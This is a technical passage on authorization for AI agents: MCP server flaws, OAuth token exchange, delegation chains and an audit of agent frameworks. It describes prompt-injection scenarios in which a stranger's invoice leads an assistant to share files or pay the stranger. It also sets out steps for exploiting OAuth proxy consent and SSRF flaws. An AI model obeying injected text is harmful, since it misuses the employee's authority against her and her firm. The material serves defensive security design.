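Jia and Peng of Huawei call the leftover permissions "residual privilege". They propose that an agent plan its tasks first and request all the necessary scopes at once. That would reduce the three prompts to one, but the assistant would then have permission to share files during the first task. They therefore recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke it when the work is done. A narrower access token limits the damage if it is stolen. Revocation matters more against prompt injection, because a client that keeps a refresh token covering all three scopes can restore the broad access without asking the employee.

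A firm could also give the assistant separate connections for reading and sharing, each with its own grant, and enable the sharing connection only when an employee asks the assistant to share something. This would bring back some of the prompts that the union rule avoids, but only for the operations that could do the most damage. The gap between what a token permits and what the agent's tasks use is one measure of the firm's exposure.

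### Servers that do not follow these rules

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server can accept requests without a token, in which case the rules about scopes and audiences have no effect. Servers that support authorization and communicate over the web should follow the specification.

Local servers should not follow it. They run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output. They take their credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A developer might put an access key for the file store there, and the server then uses that key for every request, without a `resource` parameter or a prompt about scopes. The outcome depends on the permissions of whoever supplied the key. If colleagues copy the developer's configuration, they all share her credential, as in the third arrangement.

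A local server also runs with the same privileges as the client on the user's machine, unless someone confines it. It may therefore be able to open the user's files directly, regardless of what its key for the online store permits. A firm that reviewed only the OAuth grants its employees approved would miss both the key and this local access.

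## MCP servers as confused deputies

Many MCP servers offer data held by another service. They accept one token from an agent and use a token of their own to call that service. This makes them deputies, and callers can misuse their authority in several ways.

### Two tokens with separate limits

Suppose the firm's file store does not offer an MCP server, so the firm uses one from another company. The employee now approves access twice, once so the assistant can get a token for the MCP server, and once so the MCP server, acting as an OAuth client, can get a token for the file store. The Model Context Protocol requires these tokens to be separate, and the file store's own authorization server issues the second.

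The MCP server has tools for reading, writing and sharing files, so its token for the file store permits all three. The assistant's token has only the scope `files:read`. If an invoice leads the assistant to call the sharing tool, the MCP server should refuse. But if it checks only that the assistant's token is genuine, it will call the file store with its own token, and the file store will share the folder. The file store never receives the assistant's token, so it cannot detect the missing scope.

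What the assistant can do through the server is therefore:

operations the server's code allows this caller ∩ operations the server's own token covers

This formula includes the scopes of the assistant's token only if the server's code checks them for each tool. A developer has to write that check by hand because the two authorization servers have their own scope names, which may not match.

A missing check does the most damage when the server uses one service account for every caller, because it then exposes everything the account can reach.

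Grafana's MCP server, which connects agents to monitoring software, used such an account. In July 2026, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) disclosed what the company called a confused-deputy flaw. Without logging in, a remote caller could choose the address to which the server sent a request with its service-account token attached, and so have the token sent to himself. Like Tymshare's compiler, the server used its own authority on a target that the caller had named.

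The first fix stopped the server from sending its token to other addresses but did not restrict which addresses it could contact, according to Grafana Labs' follow-up advisory, *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)*. A caller with access to one of the tools could still direct requests to services inside the operator's network and read the replies. The server's position in the network also gave it ambient authority that was not recorded in any token.

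### A remembered consent that serves the wrong client

Even a server that checks scopes correctly can issue a token to the wrong party. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how this happens in a proxy server, which connects many MCP clients to one outside service. The flaw needs four conditions:

- **Fixed upstream ID:** the proxy uses the same client ID at the outside service, whichever MCP client it is serving.
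- **Open registration:** any program can register with the proxy as a client and choose the address that will receive its authorization codes.
- **Remembered consent:** after the user first approves the proxy, the outside service stores a cookie in her browser and stops asking.
- **No consent per client:** the proxy does not ask the user itself whether she approves a particular MCP client.

Suppose the employee has connected her assistant to the file store through such a proxy. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and persuades her to open a link that starts authorizing that client. The file store recognizes the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips its consent page. The proxy treats the result as her approval and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges the code for a token and can use the file store as her.

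Her original approval answered the question of whether the proxy could act for her. Nobody asked whether the attacker's client could use the proxy.

Removing any one of the four conditions would stop this attack. The protections that the guidance requires all address the lack of per-client consent. One adds that consent, and the others prevent an attacker from bypassing it.

| Required protection | How it helps to remove "no consent per client" |
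|---|---|
| A list of the clients each user has approved, which the proxy checks before contacting the outside service | Makes the proxy ask about each new client |
| A consent page with the client's name, the outside service's scopes and the return address | Lets the user recognize an unfamiliar client |
| Consent cookies tied to one client ID | Keeps approval of one client from covering another |
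| An exact match between the requested and registered return addresses | Keeps an attacker from using an approved client's ID with his own address |
| A random, single-use value that the proxy stores only after approval and checks when the browser returns | Keeps an attacker from skipping the consent page |

The guidance focuses on this condition because a proxy's developer often cannot change the others. The outside service decides whether to remember consent. It may not let unknown programs register, in which case the proxy has to use one fixed ID for everyone. The developer can close or restrict the proxy's own registration, but the proxy would then work with fewer clients.

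FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, had this flaw in its ready-made proxy component. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), the component did not properly check the user's consent when it received an authorization code from GitHub, which skips its consent page for clients the user has already authorized. Version 3.2.0 fixed this. The case shows why the table's last protection covers the browser's return as well as the start of the process. One mistake in a shared component can also affect many servers whose developers wrote no OAuth code.

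### Forwarding the client's token

Instead of giving the MCP server a separate token, a developer could have it forward the assistant's token to the file store. The file store would then apply that token's scopes directly, and the unwanted sharing request would fail. However, the Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough. An MCP server may not accept or pass on tokens meant for another service.

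Passthrough works only if two services accept the same token, so it defeats the audience rule and its protection against a dishonest server. A client could also use its token to call the file store directly, bypassing any rate limits, request checks or monitoring on the MCP server. The file store might become the confused deputy if it trusts a forwarded token because it assumes the MCP server has already validated it.

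Passthrough also makes the audit records at both services less reliable. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, the MCP server may be unable to read a token issued by another service's authorization server, in which case it cannot tell its clients apart. The file store's log may attribute the request to the identity in the token and omit the MCP server that sent it. If someone shared the payroll folder, an investigator could find an entry that appeared to come straight from the employee's assistant, with no sign that another company's server had handled the request and might have changed it.

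Separate tokens make a better record possible, but the services still have to log the requests. The file store can log that the MCP server made the call, and the MCP server can log which user and client requested it. An investigator needs both logs and a way to match their entries. If the MCP server uses one service account for everyone, only its own log can identify the user.

The ban on passthrough depends on tokens having the right audience. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes another error in FastMCP's proxy component, which ignored the client's `resource` parameter and issued tokens for a base address from its configuration instead of the MCP server the client had named. Servers behind the same base address could then accept each other's tokens even if each checked the audience as required.

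### How often deployed servers have such flaws

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for MCP servers on the public internet using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. They sent each candidate the protocol's opening message and kept those that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of the live servers by hand and found one false match.

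| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Live servers that used OAuth | 2,428 |
| OAuth servers that advertised open registration | 1,118 |
| Servers tested in depth | 119 |

Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used fixed keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth. The unauthenticated share overstates how much sensitive data is at risk, because most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one let any caller query more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names, addresses and phone numbers. A server like this is the simplest kind of confused deputy, because it uses its access for anyone who connects.

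For the detailed tests, the researchers connected to each server through an ordinary MCP client and recorded the traffic. Their software reconstructed each full authorization, looked for missing protections, and sent altered requests to see whether the server refused them. The researchers checked every finding by hand and stopped before taking over any real account.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was accepting any return address from an anonymous program that registered as a client. On 81 servers, a client could omit or weaken the one-time secret that protects an authorization code from theft. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the user where the code would go.

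A different group of 81 servers, 68% of those tested, relied on a second authorization at an outside service. The two groups may overlap, and their equal size appears to be a coincidence. Flaws specific to this second authorization affected 18 servers, which is 15% of all those tested and 22% of those that could have had them. They were of two types:

- On 12 servers, the MCP server required the one-time secret from the agent's client but did not use one in its own request to the outside service.
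- On 7 servers, the MCP server placed the client's return address inside a value that passed through the user's browser, and did not check whether anyone had changed it. An attacker could have the authorization result sent to himself.

One server had both. Zhou and colleagues recommend storing the return address on the server and sending only a random reference to it through the browser.

The study did not test for the proxy consent flaw itself, so it gives no figure for how many servers have it. Its results suggest that some of the conditions for the flaw are common. All 119 servers had open registration, though the researchers required this for inclusion, and servers with a second authorization typically use one fixed ID for it. The study did not count how many outside services remember consent or how many proxies ask the user to approve each client.

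The way the researchers chose the 119 servers also limits what the overall result can show. They left out servers that require manual registration because they could not automate those tests. From the 1,118 with advertised open registration, they removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 573 they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The untestable group included 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well have been more carefully run. The final sample is about 5% of the OAuth servers they found, and the search engines would have missed many on private networks.

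Registration flaws affected 115 of the 119 servers. Only servers with open registration can have these flaws, so the sample was bound to look worse on this point than OAuth servers in general. But 102 servers had weak one-time secrets, incomplete consent pages, or both, and these problems do not depend on open registration. Poor practice seems widespread among the servers the researchers could test, but their data cannot be used to estimate a rate for all MCP servers.

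### Servers that do not tell callers apart

A server can also complete an authorization correctly and then let the wrong caller use it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. A legitimate user authorizes the server, which stores the resulting credential or a record that authorization succeeded. When another program calls a tool, the server finds the stored authorization and proceeds. Any program that can reach the server can therefore use that authorization without stealing a credential.

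The researchers found servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data that worked this way. Each logged in once at startup with a powerful credential and used it for every later call. Anyone who could call the Slack server's tools could read and post messages under the account's name, and Slack could not distinguish those requests from legitimate ones.

Huang and colleagues analyzed the published code of 6,137 MCP servers. Their software traced the code that handles tool calls to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and checked whether the server authorized the current caller along the way. Where the code left this unclear, the software ran the server and tried the call. They report that 2,846 servers (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization.

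Their breakdown of these servers changes the picture somewhat. Its percentages imply that it covers only about 5,400 servers, which would put the insecure share nearer to 53%. A server could fall into more than one class:

| Class | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with a cached result for later calls | 242 |
| Checks during operation that rely on stored state or are incomplete | 1,639 |

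Only 242 servers clearly reuse one cached authorization for all callers. The largest class includes both cases of reused state and cases where checks are merely inconsistent, so the headline figure is a better measure of weak authorization in general than of confusion between callers. The paper's statement that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization is also stronger than these numbers support.

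This study examined code, and many of the servers may run on one person's computer with one client. Caching that person's authorization does little harm until someone makes the server available to others. The weakness is then easy to overlook because the code has not changed and the original user notices no difference. Zhou and colleagues examined servers that outsiders could already reach, so the two studies complement each other.

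Huang and colleagues propose that a server create a separate session for each connection when the client first makes contact, and tie the authorization to that session. This fix is outdated for servers that follow the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's changelog, the revision removed both protocol sessions and the opening exchange in which the server would have created them.

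A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the client returns it as an ordinary tool argument. The Model Context Protocol's guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, since an attacker might obtain it. This applies even to a long random handle, which resembles an object capability because it names a resource and is hard to guess. The server should store the handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and refuse the handle from anyone else. The same rule suits upstream tokens that the server stores.

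### What the end of open registration changes

The July 2026 revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, the mechanism behind the open registration that Zhou and colleagues tested. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) advises developers not to add it to new software. It remains in the specification, and the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027.

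Its replacement lets a client use a web address as its ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) explains that the address leads to a document listing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server downloads the document, confirms that the ID inside it matches the web address, and rejects any return address the document does not list. An attacker can no longer get an anonymous ID by submitting a familiar name with his own return address. He has to publish the document on a domain he controls, which a user may notice and an operator can block.

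The Model Context Protocol's proposal for the new method of identifying clients lets open servers accept any client with an HTTPS address, including an attacker's, while stricter servers accept only trusted domains. A proxy that accepts every such client still meets the first three conditions of the consent flaw if it uses a fixed upstream ID and the outside service remembers consent. The specification's consent requirement mentions only dynamically registered clients, but proxies should ask for consent for each new client, however it identifies itself.

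The new method also does not stop a malicious program on the user's computer from posing as a legitimate one. Many desktop clients receive their codes at a `localhost` address, which refers to the user's machine, and another program there can use the same address. The specification therefore requires the authorization server to show the hostname of the return address and recommends an extra warning for `localhost` addresses.

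The new method also introduces a risk, because the authorization server has to download a document from an address that an unknown client supplies. An attacker could supply the address of a private service inside the operator's network, causing the same kind of confusion that affected Grafana's server. To prevent this, authorization servers need to block internal addresses.

During the transition, clients that support both methods should use the old one only as a fallback. An attacker can still use the old method for as long as a server offers it, so an operator gains little from supporting the new method until they also close or restrict the old one.

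### Why the flaws persist and what repairs them

Zhou and colleagues attribute the flaws partly to speed. The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Later versions added OAuth in March 2025 and mandatory audience checks in June. The researchers think many developers built just enough for clients to connect and left out checks that nobody would miss in normal use. Ready-made OAuth libraries also made open registration easy to turn on.

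The underlying security practices are much older than MCP. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July revision introduced no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mainly clarified how to apply established ones. The server's double role is less familiar. A developer may follow the rules for securing both the connection from the agent and the connection to the outside service, and still fail to link a request on one side to the right permission on the other.

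For the firm's file server, that link requires four steps on every tool call:

1. Verify that the assistant's token was meant for this server, and read the user's identity from it.
2. Check that the token's scopes cover the tool and the requested operation.
3. Select the file-store token that belongs to this user, and send it only to the file store's fixed address.
4. Record the user, the client and the request, with a reference that also appears in the file store's log if possible.

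With these steps, the sharing request from the earlier example fails at the scope check, and the intern's request for the salary file fails at the file store.

Some developers isolate the server instead by running it in a container that limits which files and programs it can use. Huang and colleagues regard this as reducing the damage without removing the cause. Isolation works well against a caller who tries to run commands on the server's machine. It does much less for the Slack server, because an unauthorized caller needs only the network access and valid Slack credential that the server must have to do its job.

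## Passing authority along a chain of agents

An agent that gives a subagent part of a task also has to give it some authority. It could forward its own token, but the subagent could then do everything that token permits. If the subagent used a powerful credential of its own instead, it would become a deputy, like an MCP server. A safer option is to issue a new token at each hop to record whose task it is and who is carrying it out. OAuth has had a standard for this since 2020, and engineers have proposed several additions to it for agents.

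### Exchanging one token for another

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program gives an authorization server one token and receives another. The request can contain two tokens:

- **Subject token:** identifies the party for whom the program makes the request, such as an employee. Every request needs one.
- **Actor token:** identifies the party that will use the new token, such as an agent. It is optional.

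The new token can express delegation or impersonation. With delegation, it identifies both the employee and the agent, so a service can detect that the agent is acting for her. With impersonation, it identifies only the employee, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from her. In the standard's examples, a request without an actor token leads to impersonation. Including an actor token does not guarantee delegation, because the authorization server determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

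These tokens are usually JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of named fields called claims. The standard adds two claims for delegation. The `act` claim identifies the current actor and can contain another `act` claim for the previous actor. The `may_act` claim identifies a party that may act for the subject, and the authorization server can check it before issuing a new token.

### A payment in three hops

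Suppose the employee asks the firm's assistant to pay an invoice. The assistant is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents. It passes the payment to a finance subagent, which calls the payment service. In simplified form, the three tokens are:

```
Token 1, from the employee's application to the orchestrator
  sub:      employee
  aud:      orchestrator
  scope:    invoices:read payments:create
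  may_act:  { sub: orchestrator }

Token 2, from the orchestrator to the finance subagent
  sub:      employee
  aud:      finance-subagent
  scope:    payments:create
  act:      { sub: orchestrator }
  may_act:  { sub: finance-subagent }

Token 3, from the finance subagent to the payment service
  sub:      employee
  aud:      payment-service
  scope:    payments:create
  act:      { sub: finance-subagent,
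              act: { sub: orchestrator } }
```

The subject (`sub`) is the employee throughout, while the audience (`aud`) changes at each hop. To get Token 2, the orchestrator sends the authorization server Token 1 as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. The server checks that `may_act` names the orchestrator, then issues Token 2 without the scope for reading invoices, which the subagent does not need. The subagent then exchanges Token 2 for Token 3 in the same way. In Token 3, the outer `act` identifies the subagent as the current actor, and the inner `act` identifies the orchestrator.

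With impersonation, Token 3 would have no `act` claim, and the payment service could log the payment only as the employee's. Delegation is therefore better for agents.

The server should also authenticate the program that requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for other tokens.

### What the exchange leaves to the server

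The payment service may not use the orchestrator's entry to decide whether to accept the payment, though the entry would still help an investigator. Jones and colleagues require the service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, and they call earlier actors "informational only". If the firm stopped trusting the orchestrator, its authorization server could refuse further exchanges, but a payment service that followed the standard could not reject Token 3 for that reason.

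The standard also does not require each token to be narrower than the last. Suppose the subagent only needs to check some figures, so the orchestrator requests a Token 2 with just `invoices:read`. The subagent then requests a Token 3 with `payments:create`. The server can grant this request if its policy checks only what the employee and the subagent may do. The payment service receives only Token 3, so it cannot detect that the orchestrator withheld this permission.

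A single exchange can also grant more than the client needs. A client that requests several scopes for several services is requesting every scope at every service. A subagent that needs to read payroll records and write to the ledger might request `read` and `write` for both, which would also give it permission to change payroll records.

Revoking Token 1 may not invalidate Token 3, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens it takes in and those it issues. A short lifetime limits how long Token 3 can still be used. The token in one of the standard's examples lasts one minute.

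A firm can configure its authorization server to narrow what every token permits and to revoke later tokens when it revokes earlier ones. But the payment service couldn't check that configuration and would have to trust it. The newer proposals let the final service verify more.

### Keeping the details of a request fixed

Transaction tokens are for calls between services in one trust domain, a group of systems with common security policies, such as a firm's internal network. In *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), the system that receives a request from outside exchanges the request's access token for a transaction token, which the internal services then pass along unchanged. The transaction token's scope may not exceed the access token's, and the issuing service must refuse the exchange if it cannot determine the access token's scope. A transaction token normally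 lasts a few minutes at most.

The token can also contain the details of the request. In one of the draft's examples, it records an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. If a compromised service changed the order to 1,000 shares, the next service could compare it with the token and refuse. Similarly, the firm's payment service could check that the payee and amount had not changed since the employee made her request, but only if she had specified them. If she asked the orchestrator to pay whatever was due, the token could not include the payees, because the agents would learn them later from the invoices.

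Transaction tokens give little detail about a chain of agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the current agent, the agent that started the chain and the number of agent hops to the token. The token can also contain the lowest assurance level of any agent so far, so that a little-known outside agent cannot gain trust by sending its request through a trusted internal one. In the firm's case, the payment service could verify that the orchestrator had started the chain, the finance subagent was the current agent, and there had been two hops.

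This information stays current only if the issuing service replaces the token whenever another agent takes over. Tulshibagwale and colleagues permit replacements that do not expand the allowed actions, but warn that replacement "potentially negates the primary purpose" of transaction tokens. An agent that simply forwards the old token is not recorded in the agent context. Raut requires replacement only where a firm's policies depend on the hop count or assurance level.

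Raut's draft also differs from token exchange in its `act` claim, which always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token rather than the current actor. A payment service that applied the token exchange rule to this claim would mistake the orchestrator for the caller.

### Crossing into another organization

If the payment service belongs to a bank, it will probably accept tokens only from the bank's own authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how the finance subagent can get one:

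1. It exchanges Token 2 at the firm's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the bank's authorization server.
2. It presents the grant to the bank's server, which checks the signature with the firm's public key and identifies the employee.
3. The bank's server issues an access token for the payment service.

The grant should name only one authorization server, so that the bank's server cannot present it to a third organization.

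The payment service can verify that its own authorization server issued the token. For everything that happened at the firm, it relies on the bank's decision to trust the firm's server. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also let the servers add, remove or change claims at the boundary and do not define a format for the result. The bank may therefore receive an incomplete record of the agents involved, even if the firm kept a full one.

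The ID-JAG grant (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant) applies this pattern to single sign-on. A firm's identity provider, which handles its employees' logins, issues the grant. Another organization's authorization server accepts the grant because it already relies on the same provider for logins. The final service can then rely on that provider to confirm the employee's identity. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, suggest such a grant as an optional way to verify a user when she first authorizes an agent, but the grant does not record how that agent later divided the task.

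### Identifying each actor and proving its consent

A name such as `finance-subagent` could refer to one agent at the firm and a different one at the bank. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) therefore requires each `act` entry to identify the issuer or namespace the name belongs to. It also recommends labeling the type of actor, for example as `ai_agent`. The payment service could then tell the two agents apart and apply stricter rules to AI agents than to other software. It would not have to infer the agent from the client's ID, which fails when one registered client runs many agents.

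McGuinness leaves each organization to decide which agents may act for which users. He also cautions that an earlier actor's name in a new token does not mean the current issuer independently authenticated that actor. Unlike Raut, he reserves the outermost `act` entry for the current actor, even in transaction tokens, so someone will have to reconcile the two drafts before services can use both.

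Liu and colleagues address a different weakness. Only the authorization server writes the `act` chain, so the payment service has no evidence that the orchestrator agreed to delegate the payment. They propose a list with a signed record for each hop. Each record identifies the two agents and can include the scope or policy passed on. The server signs every record, and they recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server could not forge a delegation without the agent's key.

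Each hop's scope must be no broader than the previous hop's. If the records include the scopes, the payment service can check this itself. The server can also require the employee's approval before a hop, for example when an agent first delegates to an unfamiliar one.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

In all of these designs, an agent must ask a server for each new delegation. Another approach lets the agent make a narrower token itself. It goes back to macaroons, a 2014 token design that uses HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, or recover the key from the tag.

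Each restriction on a macaroon, called a caveat, uses the previous tag as its key:

```
tag0 = HMAC(root key, "token 81")
tag1 = HMAC(tag0, "payments only")
tag2 = HMAC(tag1, "at most $500")
```

Suppose the orchestrator holds `tag1`. It adds the $500 limit and gives the subagent `tag2` along with the text of both restrictions. The subagent can add more restrictions the same way. To remove the limit, it would need `tag1`, which it cannot recover from `tag2`. The payment service has the root key, so it can recompute the tags in order, compare the last one with the tag it received, and check the payment against each restriction.

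Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also create one, because both require the root key. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, rejects macaroons for this reason. A firm might accept the risk for its own payment service but would be reluctant to give its root key to a bank.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, uses public-key signatures instead. Each token lists the tools an agent may call, the arguments it may use and the agent's public key. To delegate, the agent signs a new token with the matching private key:

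```
token1 = Sign(issuer's key,
              limits1 + orchestrator's public key)
token2 = Sign(orchestrator's key,
              limits2 + subagent's public key + hash(token1))
```

Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer. The check covers the signatures and hashes, the number of hops, and whether each token expires no later than the one before. Most importantly, it tests whether

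C(child) ⊆ C(parent),

where C is the set of tool calls, including their arguments, that a token permits. The tokens are also sender-constrained, so the subagent must sign each call with its own key.

In Niyikiza's example, the first token lets an agent read two quarterly reports and search an index for an hour. The agent derives a second token that permits reading only one of the reports, for half an hour. At the firm, the orchestrator might hold a token for payments of up to $5,000 to any of three suppliers, and derive one that permits only a payment of $1,200 to a single supplier. The payment service would then refuse any other payee, no matter what the subagent had read.

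The hash ties each token to one parent. Without it, if the orchestrator held similar tokens for two tasks, someone could present the subagent's token as part of the wrong task, and every other check might still pass.

The guarantee also depends on whether software can tell that one restriction lies within another. This is simple for amounts but harder for file paths. For example, `/data/../payroll` appears to be inside the `/data` folder but leads out of it. Niyikiza requires every new type of restriction to come with a comparison procedure that always finishes and never accepts a broader limit. The software that checks calls must refuse any type it does not recognize. Formal verification of the narrowing rules was still in progress in June 2026.

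Neil, a participant on the OAuth mailing list, pointed out that this design gives up a useful property of macaroons. An agent that receives a narrowed macaroon does not receive the broader macaroon's tag. In Niyikiza's design, the subagent needs the earlier tokens to present the chain, and those tokens remain valid. Neil asked what would prevent the subagent from sending the orchestrator's broader token back to the orchestrator.

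The subagent cannot use that token itself because it lacks the orchestrator's private key. The orchestrator has the key, so if it accepted the returned token as proof of the subagent's authority, it would use its own broader permission for the subagent's request and become a confused deputy. Asor, whose design is similar, acknowledges that parent tokens remain valid. He relies on short lifetimes, tokens tied to a key, and early revocation. These measures work well against theft but help less in Neil's case, where the legitimate holder uses the token.

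### Asking a server or checking offline

Asor calls online exchange and offline attenuation "halves of one design", which differ in whether a server takes part in each hop.

| | Online exchange | Offline attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next exchange immediately, but tokens it has already issued may work until they expire | A revoked token works until it expires or the checking software receives an updated revocation list |
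| Latency | One request to the server for each new token | No request to the server, but more signatures to check as the chain grows |
| Trust in a central issuer | The server decides every hop | The issuer sets the outer limits, and each agent decides how much to pass on |

Online exchange allows immediate revocation only if the server also takes part when an agent uses a token. Sweeney's draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes an online protocol in which revoking one delegation also revokes those derived from it in real time. Niyikiza leaves revoking individual tokens out of his specification and recommends short lifetimes. Asor adds a revocation list that the software that checks tokens can store, but a revoked token may still work until that software fetches the latest list.

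The saving in latency matters most when agents start many subagents. An orchestrator with 20 subagents would need 20 exchanges to give each its own token, and it could not delegate while the server was down. Offline attenuation would let it create all 20 tokens itself, but the issuer would have no record of them, so an investigator would depend on logs kept elsewhere.

Neither approach removes the need to trust the issuer. Anyone who stole its signing key could create valid tokens with whatever permissions they liked.

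For payments within one firm, online exchange seems better, provided the server enforces narrowing. A payment can usually wait for one more request. The offline design is also less simple here, because Niyikiza requires the checking software to remember signed calls for irreversible operations, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. If several machines accept payments, they may need to share that memory. Offline attenuation is more attractive for large numbers of read-only calls, or where agents have unreliable connections to the issuer.

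### The status of each proposal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, lets anyone submit an individual draft, so publication does not imply IETF support. A working group may later adopt a draft and develop it further. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

| Document | What it adds for the final service to verify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | The user and the current actor | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
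| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | That its own authorization server accepted another organization's grant | Approved, and awaiting publication as a Proposed Standard in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | That the details of the original request have not changed | Working-group draft, due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| ID-JAG | That the firm's identity provider vouched for the user | Working-group draft |
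| Agent context (Raut) | The first and current agents, and the number of hops | Individual draft, May version due to expire November 23, 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Which agent is acting, and of what type | Individual draft, April version due to expire November 1, 2026 |
| Delegation records (Liu and colleagues) | That each agent agreed to delegate, if it signed | Individual draft, due to expire December 8, 2026 |
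| Attenuating tokens (Niyikiza) | That no hop widened the permitted calls | Individual draft, due to expire December 17, 2026 |
| Agent delegation chain (Asor) | That no hop widened the authority | Individual draft, due to expire March 7, 2027 |

Identity chaining is the most mature of the additions. The IETF's summary reports strong support in the working group and many implementations, including version 26.5 of the login server Keycloak.

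No working group has adopted any of the designs for offline attenuation. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes another, which sends the chain in a web request header. Asor hopes to merge his design with Niyikiza's. A firm that adopts one of these designs now will probably have to change its token format later.

### A valid chain for an unintended payment

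Suppose the firm adopts the strictest of these designs, and the orchestrator's token permits payments of up to $5,000 to any account. A stranger sends an invoice for work he never did, and the orchestrator accepts it as genuine. It derives a token for the subagent that permits exactly one payment, to the stranger's account and for the amount he named. The subagent signs the call, and the payment service checks the chain. The service makes the payment because the employee authorized the orchestrator, the orchestrator delegated to the subagent, and neither agent exceeded its limits.

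Niyikiza recognizes this problem, noting that a misdirected agent can narrow a token in a way that serves an attacker, and that the software checking the chain cannot detect unintended use within a token's limits. A signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not whether the employee wanted the payment or a stranger's text led the agent to make it.

The chain gives more protection if someone sets the limits before an agent reads untrusted text. If the employee names the payee and the maximum amount at the start, the first token can contain both, and no later agent can loosen either limit. If she asks the orchestrator to pay whatever is due, the firm could require her approval for each new payee, but she would need a way to check the invoice without relying on the orchestrator's summary.

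## When text that an agent reads directs its authority

When a sentence in a stranger's invoice leads a firm's AI assistant to pay the stranger's account, the access token still passes every check of its signature, expiry, audience and scope. The model read the employee's request and the stranger's sentence in the same context, and the resulting call contains a payee and an amount but no record of which text they came from.

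Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, not only as a weakness of models. They describe an agent system with two graphs. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it on, and the provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go. The firm's inbox belongs in both, because the assistant needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The delegation graph shows a legitimate path from the employee through the assistant to the payment service, while the provenance graph traces the account number back to a stranger. Deciding correctly whether to allow a tool call requires both graphs at the moment of the call, but an ordinary token carries only delegation information.

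### Choosing an agent's tools and authorizing its calls

A developer can limit an agent in advance by choosing which tools it has. The developer can also check whether each tool call, with its particular arguments, is permissible, which is called per-call authorization. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common software for building agents treats the choice of tools as if it also authorized each call. He calls that choice "capability gating", a term unrelated to object capabilities.

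Withholding a payment tool stops an assistant from paying anyone, but once it has the tool, the list of tools does not distinguish a payment to a supplier from one to a stranger. Many systems also check the arguments against a schema, which specifies their form. A schema can reject an amount written as a word, but it will accept a stranger's account number because that has the same form as a supplier's. Similarly, checking the form of file names would not have protected Tymshare's billing file from its compiler, because BILL was a valid name.

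### An audit of three frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit covered three frameworks, or software libraries for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public source code to see whether, after the model produces a tool call and before the tool has any outside effect, the framework checks the actual argument values against an authorization policy. To count, the check had to be deterministic, so that it didn't rely on a model's judgment. It also had to fail closed, meaning that it refuses the call if the policy doesn't permit it or if the check itself breaks down.

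None of the three had such a check by default:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks, but these observe the call and are not a reliable way to veto it. A step for human approval exists, but the developer has to add it.
- LlamaIndex confirms that a tool of that name exists and runs it with the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, the model receives an error message and the framework does not treat the attempt as a security event. A person approves calls only if the tool's author programmed that step.
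- The Stripe Agent Toolkit limits the agent to a list of actions and to the permissions of its Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

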